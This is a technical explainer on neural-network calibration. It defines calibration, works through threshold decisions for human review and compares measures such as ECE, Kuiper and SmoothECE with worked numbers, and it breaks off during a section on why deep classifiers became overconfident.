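# Calibration of neural networks, and when binary framing improves it

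## What a calibrated score is and what it is for

Calibration is the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and how often its predictions are correct. If a calibrated classifier gives a hundred predictions a confidence of 0.8, about eighty of them are correct. Calibration can only be checked over many predictions, not from a single one. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Forecasters put the chance of rain at 40 to 49% on fifteen occasions, and it rained on eight of them, or 53%, so the forecasts in that band were somewhat low.

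Neural networks now produce scores in bulk, and people act on them. A moderation system uses a score to decide whether to remove a post or pass it to a person, and a lender handles applications in much the same way. People often advise asking a network a yes-or-no question, rather than asking it to choose among many options or give a rating, to get smoother and better-calibrated scores. Whether this advice is sound depends on what people mean by it and on what calibration is.

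### From logits to probabilities

A network that sorts inputs into K classes finishes by computing K unbounded numbers, one per class, which practitioners call logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability, here 0.67, usually serves as its confidence.

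A yes-or-no output needs only one logit, z. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), converts it into the probability of "yes". A logit of 0 gives 0.5, and a logit of 2 gives 0.88. With two classes, softmax is equivalent to a sigmoid of the difference between the two logits. With more classes, softmax probabilities must still sum to one, but the probabilities from separate sigmoids need not.

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, most often the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is. The loss on a single case depends only on the probability given to the true class, but the average loss over many cases that receive the same forecast is lowest when the whole forecast matches the class frequencies. Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate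 this with a population in which 80% of cases belong to class 1 and 20% to class 2. On a single case of class 1, the forecasts (0.8, 0.2, 0.0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) have the same loss. The average loss over the population is −(0.8 ln s₁ + 0.2 ln s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the forecast probabilities of the two classes, and only (0.8, 0.2, 0.0) minimises it. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. The Brier score, which squares the errors, is another.

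### The definition, and its neighbours

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most work on deep learning now uses. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

A model's scores are calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p are right. If the fraction is lower, the model is overconfident at that score, and if it is higher, the model is underconfident. Few predictions share exactly the same score, so researchers group similar scores. The expected calibration error averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

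Accuracy is a different quantity. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 0.6 is calibrated, while one that is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.99 is not. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 frontier language models and asked each to state its confidence. The most accurate model did not come out best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its confidence accordingly. (The ranking uses the Brier score, which mixes calibration with how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, so it is not a measure of calibration alone.)

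This ability to separate cases is called discrimination, and people confuse it with calibration more often than they confuse accuracy with calibration. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Discrimination is how well scores rank the cases, regardless of the scores' scale. Its usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The constant forecast gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

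ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* illustrates the difference with an image classifier that is right half the time. If every image gets a confidence of 0.5, the scores are calibrated but give no grounds for rejecting one image over another. Another scorer gives 0.8 to half the images, where the classifier is right 80% of the time, and 0.2 to the other half, where it is right 20% of the time. These scores are also calibrated, and rejecting the low-scoring half raises accuracy on the rest to 80%. If the two scores are changed to 0.9 and 0.7, they are no longer calibrated, but a threshold of 0.8 still keeps exactly the better half. However, choosing that threshold now requires labelled data. Someone who wanted 80% accuracy and treated the scores as calibrated would see an average of 0.8, keep every image, and get 50%.

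With more than two classes, calibration can be defined in several ways, because a softmax output contains several probabilities and one can require some or all of them to match observed frequencies. Confidence calibration requires this only of the highest probability. Class-wise calibration requires it for each class separately, so among all cases where class A received 0.3, 30% should belong to A. Full calibration groups cases by the entire probability vector and requires the class frequencies within each group to match it. An example from Silva Filho and colleagues, with forty cases and three classes, shows that these three definitions differ.

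| Probabilities for A, B, C | Cases | True members of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 10 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 10 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 10 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 10 | 2, 7, 1 |

Class-wise calibration holds for every class and score in the table. For example, class A received 0.4 in 20 cases, 8 of which belong to A, and class B received 0.6 in 20 cases, 12 of which belong to B. Full calibration would guarantee both class-wise and confidence calibration, but it fails in every row. Confidence calibration holds at 0.6, where 12 of 20 predictions are right, and fails at 0.4, where the top class is right in 4 + 3 = 7 of 20 cases, or 35%. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, describes class-wise calibration as the more restrictive of the two weaker notions. That is a fair rule of thumb, but the table shows that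 class-wise calibration does not guarantee confidence calibration.

### Deciding with a score

Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs 10, that sending an answer to a human reviewer costs 1, and that the reviewer always gets it right. Accepting an answer that has probability p of being correct costs 10 × (1 − p) on average. This is below 1 only when p is above 0.9, so the cheapest policy is to accept above 0.9 and review the rest. In general the threshold is

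1 − (cost of review / cost of an error)

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold minimises expected cost when confidence is calibrated. They also prove that expected cost rises with the size of any systematic bias in the confidence, whether the bias is upward or downward.

Suppose a model scores a batch of answers at 0.95 but gets only 80% of them right. The rule accepts them all. The scores imply an expected cost of 0.5 per answer, but the actual cost is 10 × 0.2 = 2, twice the cost of reviewing each one. If the scores had been an accurate 0.8, the same rule would have sent every answer to review.

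Errors of this kind are common in language models. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as approving loans and spotting toxic comments, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated the decision to a person. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Their thresholds for acting without escalating also differed. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time at an accuracy of about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. When Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was told that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, its share of cost-optimal decisions rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%. It reached 78.8% when the model also reasoned at length. Fine-tuning on worked cost calculations did much better, but in that case the prompt supplied the accuracy figure. These results favour taking a score from the model and applying the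 threshold outside it.

The same arithmetic applies to abstention, when a system declines to answer. Chow published the rule for classifiers in 1970, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates it: if an error carries a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c, the classifier rejects a case when its highest class probability is at most 1 − c. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) turns the rule into a marking scheme for language models. For a confidence threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p), which beats abstaining only if p exceeds 0.9. A model needs calibrated confidence to do well under this scheme, but it loses nothing by guessing if it is marked on accuracy alone.

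Because human reviewers also make mistakes, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) subtracts their error rate from the threshold. With the costs above and a reviewer who leaves 5% of answers wrong, review is worthwhile only when the score is below 0.85. This adjustment assumes that the reviewer is equally good on every case, which is not true of a doctor who has known some patients for years. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the component that decides who handles a case must be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases where the person is better than the model. It cannot be calibrated that finely when the person relies on information the system does not have.

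Setting the costs is often harder than applying them. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) prices review at the reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly rate, and an error at the projected loss of revenue from customers who leave. The second figure is a guess that will need revising. If errors turn out to cost 20 rather than 10, the threshold moves from 0.9 to 0.95 and the model stays the same. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that a change in the mix of cases can be handled similarly. A yes-or-no classifier trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives, then deployed where positives are four times as common as negatives, needs its threshold lowered from 0.5 to 0.2. Without calibration, one could still find each new threshold by trial on labelled data, but would have to repeat the search after every change.

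One could instead build the costs into training by weighting some errors more heavily. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues against this when objectives may shift, because weighted training can push cases with different probabilities towards the same score, and no later threshold can separate them. His proof assumes that the weighting makes extra information less valuable to the learner, which he admits can fail to hold for common choices of weights. He also accepts that a model with the costs built in may serve people better when they find it hard to turn a probability into a decision.

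Calibration also puts scores from different sources on one scale. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) uses Bayes' rule to combine a model's probability with a person's verdict. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, and a person who is right 80% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, answers "no". The weight for yes is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the weight for no is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the chance of yes is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or about 37%. If an overconfident model had given the same case 0.9, the result would have been 69%, and the decision would have changed from no to yes.

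The calculation assumes that, given the true answer, the person's mistakes are independent of the model's. Nalisnick and colleagues find that the combined prediction becomes increasingly miscalibrated as the model approaches the best possible predictor and the independence assumption fails. Astronomers encountered a milder form of this problem when they pooled several calibrated classifiers to search for gravitational lenses. *A Bayesian Approach to Strong Lens Finding* (2023) warns that the pooled score may itself need recalibrating.

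### An average over cases

Every use so far relies on an average. A score of 0.7 describes all the cases that received it, each of which turns out either right or wrong. The definition conditions on the score rather than the individual case because no one can repeat the same day a hundred times to see how often it rains.

The set may also contain groups with very different accuracy. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examined answers to computer-security questions to which a predictor had assigned 70 to 80% confidence. Mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so calibration looked excellent. But accuracy was 50.0% where the model's written reasoning had weighed several plausible answers and 90.6% on the remaining questions, at almost the same mean confidence. If an error costs four times as much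 as a review, a person should review any answer with confidence below 0.75. A typical answer from either group would be accepted without review, though a person should have reviewed every answer in the less accurate group.

A stronger condition, multicalibration, requires calibration within each of a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap. It guarantees nothing about groups outside that collection. The security predictor had already been multicalibrated by topic, but the problem lay in a smaller group within a topic. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search for miscalibrated groups automatically by learning which inputs have errors in the same direction. Across twelve language models and four benchmarks, they often found regions of overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out in the overall figures, though some model-benchmark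 pairs showed a mostly uniform bias.

### How people read the number

When a person makes the final decision, calibration helps only as far as that person uses the score well. Nalisnick and colleagues cite two user studies in which better-calibrated scores gave people no extra benefit. Part of the reason may be that people can do some of the recalibrating themselves, as Li and Steyvers (2026) suggest in *Learning to Trust*.

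In one experiment, 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw an AI's verdict on which colour was more numerous along with its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours were equally numerous, so only the confidence was informative. When the AI was overconfident, participants' accuracy rose from 55% over the first ten trials to 87% over the last ten of fifty, about the same as the 86% reached by participants whose AI had no such bias. A reversed scale, on which high confidence signalled a wrong answer, was much harder to learn. Accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never really learned the scale.

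The conditions made learning easy. Feedback immediately followed every trial, and the scores separated right from wrong so sharply that an ideal observer would have judged 97% of cases correctly. A radiologist who hears back about a diagnosis months later, if at all, has far less to learn from.

### What binary framing can mean

Asking yes-or-no questions is supposed to make scores smoother as well as better calibrated. Smooth scores vary finely from case to case instead of bunching on a few values, as ratings out of ten tend to. Scores can be smooth without being calibrated, for example if a network spreads them over hundreds of distinct values that are all 0.2 too high. The phrase "asking a yes-or-no question" also covers at least three different operations, which have little in common beyond the two possible answers.

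One approach is to fit a small recalibration function to a yes-or-no event, using held-out examples. The function adjusts the network's scores and leaves the network itself unchanged. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) points out that confidence and class-wise calibration both involve only a single event ("the prediction is correct", "the case belongs to class A") and its estimated probability. Methods made for two classes can therefore be used for these kinds of calibration in many-class problems. Full calibration does not reduce in this way, and *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) does not include it in its family of reductions.

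Another option is to train the network with yes-or-no outputs. In the one-versus-rest arrangement, each class has its own sigmoid, which scores whether the input belongs to that class, instead of sharing a softmax with the other classes. This changes what the network learns as well as how we read its outputs. The scores need not add up to one, so an image may score 0.7 for "dog" and 0.6 for "wolf".

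With a language model, binary framing can also mean asking a two-way question in the prompt, such as whether a proposed answer is correct, and using the probability of "yes" or "true" as the score. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses one such score, P(True), alongside confidence that the model states outright. This method requires no training or fitted function, so the score's calibration depends on how the model already responds to the question. An answer key can show how often answers scored 0.8 are correct, but if the question is whether an essay is good, someone must first decide whose judgment counts as the truth.

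## Measuring calibration

Checking a model's confidence scores takes four steps: collecting predictions on labeled cases not used in training, plotting accuracy against confidence, computing a calibration error with its uncertainty, and reporting a proper scoring rule and AUROC alongside it. The arithmetic is easy, but grouping the predictions is difficult because it requires deciding how close two scores must be to share a group.

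### The reliability diagram

Held-out cases are necessary because a network can be right about nearly all its training examples, regardless of its accuracy on new ones. For each case, the evaluator records the confidence, c, and the outcome, y, which is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. For a yes-or-no event such as rain, c is the probability of "yes" and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a hundred predictions turn out as follows.

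| Confidence | Cases | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, usually after sorting the cases into bins. The points of a calibrated model lie near the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Lane recommends placing each point at the mean confidence of its bin instead of the midpoint, because the scores in a bin may cluster near one edge. He also adds error bars. The standard error of an accuracy a over n cases is √(a(1 − a)/n), which is 0.05 for the top row of the table and 0.11 for the bottom row. The diagram should also show the number of cases in each bin, as Silva Filho and colleagues do with a histogram under the plot, so that readers can distinguish a point based on five cases from one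 based on five thousand.

### Computing the error

The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps in the diagram, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, n is the total, and acc_b and conf_b are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. The maximum calibration error takes the largest gap instead:

MCE = max_b |acc_b − conf_b|

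For the table, ECE is 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.07, and MCE is 0.11. MCE suits settings where poor calibration in one range of scores could do serious harm. But it depends on a single bin, often one with very few cases, so it can be mostly noise.

The two usual proper scores need no bins:

Log loss = −(1/n) Σ_i [y_i ln c_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − c_i)]

Brier score = (1/n) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

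The hundred predictions have a log loss of 0.584 and a Brier score of 0.187. The eight wrong answers at 0.95 account for about 41% of the log loss. A single wrong answer at a confidence of 1 would make the log loss infinite, whereas no case can add more than 1/n to the Brier score. These formulas score only the confidence. The Brier score for a whole probability vector sums the squared errors over all classes. This doubles the score when there are two classes, so figures from different papers may differ by a factor of two. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is a modest 0.65.

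*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) computes the standard error of the Brier score by dividing the standard deviation of the individual losses by √n, which gives 0.027 in the example. For a smoothed version of ECE, it uses the bootstrap. It draws n cases with replacement from the original n, recomputes the error, repeats this 1,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap shows how much an estimate varies between samples, but it doesn't correct the upward bias that ECE estimates usually have.

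A second simulation estimates the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show. It keeps the confidences, makes each prediction right with a probability equal to its confidence, and computes ECE on the simulated outcomes. Lane describes a more general form, consistency resampling, that draws outcomes from any assumed relation between confidence and accuracy. With the confidences in the table, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.05 on a hundred cases, so the measured 0.07 is weak evidence of miscalibration. The top row is stronger evidence. Its fifty predictions at 0.95 should include 2.5 errors on average, but they include eight. A calibrated model would make eight or more errors in about one in 300 such samples. Even allowing for the choice of the worst of three rows, the overconfidence at 0.95 is probably real.

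### How ECE misleads

Suppose that 18 of the 20 predictions at 0.55 had been right, rather than 11. The model would then be underconfident at that score by 0.35, and ECE would rise to 0.055 + 0.015 + 0.07 = 0.14. If the evaluator instead used two bins of equal width, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, all hundred predictions would fall into the upper bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 81%. ECE would be zero, because the overconfidence at the higher scores would cancel the underconfidence at 0.55. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) explain in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that, sampling noise aside, the binned error never exceeds the true error.

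Narrow bins prevent cancelling but make the estimate noisier because each bin holds fewer cases. Accuracy in a bin of six cases will differ from the mean confidence by chance, and because ECE takes absolute values, these chance gaps add up instead of averaging out. Chatterjee and Barber calculate this effect for a perfectly calibrated model whose scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. With K equal-width bins and n cases, the version of ECE that squares the gaps averages about K/(6n), when it should be zero. For 15 bins and 100 cases that is 0.025, the value produced by a gap of 0.16 between accuracy and mean confidence in every bin. With 10,000 cases the equivalent gap is 0.016.

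Researchers have proposed several rules for the number of bins. One, which Chatterjee and Barber cite, makes it proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as many cases allow twice as many bins. Another adds bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next, and *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for language models. No rule can be right for every model, because the best number depends on how the error varies along the scale, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. When Chatterjee and Barber measured four sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews, ten bins worked well for two and inconsistently for the other two. One bin for every twenty cases gave estimates that were persistently too high.

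The placement of the bins also affects how reliable the measurement is. Equal-width bins each cover the same range of scores. If 90% of the scores lie above 0.9, one of ten such bins holds 90% of the cases, and the accuracies in the other nine are noisy. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of cases, so their accuracies are about equally reliable, though a bin may cover a wide range where scores are sparse.

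Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, compared 17 estimators of calibration error for yes-or-no classifiers. To know the true error, they took the scores of 176 real classifiers, fitted a relation between score and outcome, and drew new outcomes from that relation. Most of the estimators that, like ECE, learn the relation and measure the error on the same cases overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials. The researchers' own method fits a recalibration function on part of the data and measures how much it lowers a suitable loss on the rest. Versions of it overestimated the error in only 13 to 34% of trials, because a badly fitted function lowers the estimate. Plain ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was still about as accurate as the default version of their method. Most of these classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, so the results may not carry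 over to models with large errors.

Even with unlimited data, a tiny change in a model's scores can greatly change its ECE. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, consider two equally common cases, one whose outcome is always 0 and one whose outcome is always 1. A model that gives both a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives the first 0.499 and the second 0.501, the unbinned ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499, because each score now identifies its case. The binned ECE depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. An odd number puts both scores in the middle bin, where their errors cancel, while an even number puts a boundary between them, so the errors don't cancel.

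The same sensitivity makes ECE impossible to estimate in general. When every score in a sample is distinct, each has only one outcome, and no test can distinguish a calibrated forecaster from one whose outcomes follow some rule based on the later decimal places of the scores. Chatterjee and Barber show formally that for any estimator and any sample size, there is a distribution of cases on which the average estimate is far from the true ECE. Every practical estimate therefore assumes that accuracy changes fairly gradually with the score.

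*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that high accuracy can also produce a low ECE even when the scores are uninformative. A model that is right 97% of the time and always reports 0.99 has an ECE of only 0.02, although a constant score cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Most papers compute ECE using only the probability of the top class. Suppose a classifier gives classes A, B and C the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on a hundred cases, of which 60 belong to A, 10 to B and 30 to C. The top-class probability is right and ECE is zero, but B's probability is 0.2 too high and C's is 0.2 too low. If C is the dangerous diagnosis, its true probability is three times the predicted one. Computing ECE for each class separately reveals this error. Checking the whole probability vector is much harder, because cases with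 similar vectors become scarce as the number of classes grows. On classifiers with 3 to 26 classes, Berta and colleagues found that an existing kernel-based estimator was too high in 99% of trials, while their own typically recovered about 72% of the true error summed over classes.

### Cumulative measures

One way to avoid choosing bins is to add up the errors in order of score. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, sort the cases from the lowest score to the highest and keep a running total of outcome minus score:

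C_k = (1/n) Σ_{i ≤ k} (y_i − c_i)

They plot C_k against k/n. The line stays close to zero if the model is calibrated and slopes down where the model is overconfident. The slope between any two points equals the average error of the cases between them. The Kuiper measure is the line's highest value minus its lowest, counting the starting value of zero. It equals the largest total error, in either direction, over any unbroken stretch of scores. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure is the line's greatest distance from zero.

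In the original example, the line stands at 0 after the predictions at 0.55, at −0.015 after those at 0.75, and at −0.07 at the end. The Kuiper measure is therefore at least 0.07, and the random order of tied scores adds a little. To judge whether that is more than noise, divide by

σ_n = (1/n) √(Σ_i c_i(1 − c_i))

which is 0.036 here. The ratio is about 2. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show that a calibrated model has an average ratio of about 1.60 in large samples (1.25 for Kolmogorov-Smirnov), so a hundred predictions again fail to settle the matter. In the altered example with the cancelling errors, the line climbs to 0.07 and returns to zero. The Kuiper measure is again about 0.07, where the single wide bin gave zero. It is still half of the ECE of 0.14, and errors that switched direction many times along the scale would cancel more thoroughly.

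Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues tried both approaches on ImageNet. Within single classes of about 1,300 images, binned errors varied greatly with the number of bins. Over all 1.28 million images, they stayed fairly stable from 8 bins to 1,024. The Kuiper measure for the full set was 0.033, a modest error, but 112 times σ_n. With a large enough sample, a significance test will find almost any real model miscalibrated, so it can't replace an estimate of how large the miscalibration is.

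The researchers prove that a calibrated model's binned error never falls to zero if the number of cases per bin stays bounded as the sample grows. Their conclusion that binned errors are "largely unusable" goes further than this proof, because evaluators can let the number of cases per bin grow with the sample. The researchers' binned errors also weight each bin by its width rather than by its number of cases, so sparse bins count for more than they do in ordinary ECE.

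### Smoothing and comparing neighbours

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace bins with a moving average. First choose a width, σ. At each point t between 0 and 1, average the errors y − c over all cases, giving most weight to those whose scores lie within about σ of t. The weights follow a bell curve, K_σ, which folds back at 0 and 1 so that none of it falls outside the scale. Then take absolute values and add up over the whole scale:

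smECE_σ = ∫ |(1/n) Σ_i K_σ(t, c_i)(y_i − c_i)| dt

A wider curve lets more errors cancel, so the result falls as σ rises and equals σ at exactly one width. That width is the SmoothECE, which a computer finds by repeatedly halving the search range. The evaluator has no settings to choose. On one dataset that Błasiok and Nakkiran plot, ECE with 15 bins is 0.161 and SmoothECE is 0.138 ± 0.016.

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes the distance from calibration as the standard for judging calibration measures. This distance is the smallest average change that would make the predictions calibrated. SmoothECE is always between half this distance and twice its square root. The upper limit is loose, since a distance of 0.01 allows a SmoothECE of up to 0.2. Still, with SmoothECE, small changes in the scores can no longer cause a jump from 0 to 0.499. In Gopalan and Hu's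 example, the scores 0.499 and 0.501 give a SmoothECE of about 0.02.

Smoothing is a poor choice when a forecaster uses only a few values. Błasiok and Nakkiran cite Finnish rain forecasts, which come in multiples of 10%, as an example and recommend giving each value its own bin. The same advice applies to a language model that outputs confidence values in round numbers.

Chatterjee and Barber's alternative estimates the average squared gap from neighbouring cases. It sorts the cases by score, multiplies each error y − c by the next case's error, and divides the sum of the products by n. In a calibrated model, neighbouring errors are independent and the products average zero, so there is no upward bias. Where the model is overconfident, neighbouring errors tend to both be negative, so their product tends to be positive. In simulations and on the sentiment classifiers, this method came closer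 to the reference value than binned estimates did, though for the classifiers the reference was itself a bias-corrected binned estimate from 50,000 reviews.

### Splitting the Brier score

A model with a lower Brier score than another isn't necessarily better calibrated, because the score contains two quantities. Take the cases that share a confidence c, and let a be their accuracy. For each case,

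c − y = (c − a) + (a − y)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (c − a)² + 2(c − a)(a − y) + (a − y)². Averaged over the group, the middle term vanishes because the outcomes average to a, and the last term becomes a(1 − a), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. The group's average squared error is therefore

(c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first part, averaged over all groups, is the squared calibration error. The second is the refinement error, the uncertainty that would remain if every score were replaced with its group's accuracy. It is zero if the predictions in each group are all right or all wrong, and largest if all groups have the same accuracy. The split is exact when all scores in a group are equal, but only approximate for bins that mix different scores.

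For the hundred predictions:

- Calibration error: 0.5 × 0.11² + 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0² = 0.0068
- Refinement error: 0.5 × 0.84 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.1797

The calibration error and refinement error add up to the Brier score of 0.1865. Replacing every score with 0.74, the model's overall accuracy, eliminates the calibration error but raises both the refinement error and the Brier score to 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924. Someone who compared the two sets of scores by ECE alone would choose the constant, even though its Brier score is worse.

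*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits the refinement error further, into the uncertainty of the outcomes minus sharpness, which measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall rate. In the example, the refinement error is 0.1924 − 0.0127. When two models are scored on the same cases and y is a fixed event, such as whether it rained, the uncertainty is the same for both, so their Brier scores differ only through calibration and sharpness. When y records whether the model was right, the uncertainty is usually lower for a more accurate model, so its Brier score can fall without any improvement in its confidence.

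*Proper Calibeating* (2026) extends the split to every proper scoring rule. For log loss, the refinement term is the average entropy of the outcomes within each group. The calibration term measures the mismatch between score and accuracy by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows very large when a confident score is badly wrong. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) notes that ECE is not the calibration term of any proper score. ECE can rank models differently from such a term. A model that is off by 0.07 everywhere has an ECE of 0.07 and a squared calibration error of 0.0049. One that is off by 0.30 on a fifth of its cases and exact on the rest has a lower ECE, 0.06, but a higher squared calibration error, 0.018.

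*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) points out that the Brier score is an upper bound on its own calibration error. This holds because neither part of the score can be negative. A model with a Brier score of 0.01 can't have a root-mean-square gap above 0.1. The corresponding limit for the hundred predictions is 0.43, which is too loose to be useful.

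### Choosing a measure and a sample size

The sample sizes below follow from the formulas above. The ECE figures assume ten equal-mass bins with an accuracy of about 0.8 in each.

| Question | Measure | Labelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| Which scores are wrong, and in which direction? | Reliability diagram with counts | At an accuracy of 0.8, 64 per bin for a standard error of 0.05, or 400 per bin for 0.02 |
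| How large is the average gap? | ECE with equal-mass bins | A calibrated model still shows about 0.03 at 1,000 cases and 0.01 at 10,000 |
| Is there a sustained error over some range of scores? | Kuiper measure | A calibrated model shows at most about 0.025 on average at 1,000 cases and 0.008 at 10,000 |
| Is there any miscalibration, even if its direction varies? | Products of neighbouring errors | With evenly spread scores, a 5% test starts to detect root-mean-square gaps of about 0.10 at 1,000 cases and 0.055 at 10,000 |
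| How far are the scores from some calibrated set? | SmoothECE | Halving the tolerated error takes about four times as many cases |
| Which model forecasts better overall? | Brier score or log loss | The standard error shrinks with √n; for the Brier score in the example it is 0.027 at 100 cases and would be 0.0027 at 10,000 |
| Do right answers get higher scores than wrong ones? | AUROC | Enough to include plenty of the rarer outcome; at 97% accuracy, 1,000 cases contain only about 30 errors |

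When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator should resample the questions and recompute the difference between the models' losses each time. Hard questions tend to raise both losses, so the difference often varies less than either loss. Two ECE values are comparable only if the sample size and binning match, since ECE's upward bias depends on both.

Someone who plans to act on the scores may care more about how much they lose by trusting them than about the calibration error itself. Gopalan and Hu show that if a decision's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, taking the scores at face value loses at most twice the ECE, compared with the best possible use of the same scores. The actual loss is often much smaller. With the earlier costs of 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for a review, payoffs span a range of 10, so an ECE of 0.07 gives a bound of 2 × 0.07 × 10 = 1.4 per answer. The rule accepts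 the 50 answers scored at 0.95 at an average cost of 1.6 each, when reviewing them would have cost 1 each. It correctly sends the other 50 to review, so the average loss over all 100 answers is 0.3. This loss comes entirely from the top group, and a model with the same ECE but all its calibration errors at scores between 0.5 and 0.8 would have caused no loss.

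## Why deep classifiers became overconfident, and what training can do about it

By 2017, accurate image classifiers were often badly overconfident. Guo and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a 5-layer design from the 1990s, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Researchers had found in 2005 that the small networks of the time were well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks, so Guo and colleagues looked for what had changed since.

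### The 2017 experiments

They changed one feature of a network at a time and measured the ECE. For depth and width they used ResNets, networks with shortcuts that carry signals past some of the layers. They tested depth by adding layers with 64 filters each, and width by adding filters to each layer of a 14-layer network. ECE rose substantially with both depth and width, though even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

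Batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network on a steady scale during training, had helped to make such deep networks practical. In a 6-layer convolutional network, it raised accuracy slightly but made calibration worse, whether the learning rate was low or high. Weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, improved calibration, but developers had largely stopped relying on it. The best 2015 models on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, used about a tenth as much as earlier models. In a 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving as Guo and colleagues increased weight decay well past the amount that gave the best accuracy.

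Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality", which is cautious, since they deliberately changed each feature and observed what happened. But they tested only a handful of networks, and we can't tell from their results how much each feature contributed to the decline in calibration across the field.

Their proposed mechanism starts from the log loss. A large network eventually classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, but the loss can still fall if the network becomes more confident. Suppose a network produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a group of training examples that all belong to the first class. New cases with the same logits belong to the three classes 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, so the scores are calibrated on new data. Doubling all the logits, and then doubling them again, has this effect:

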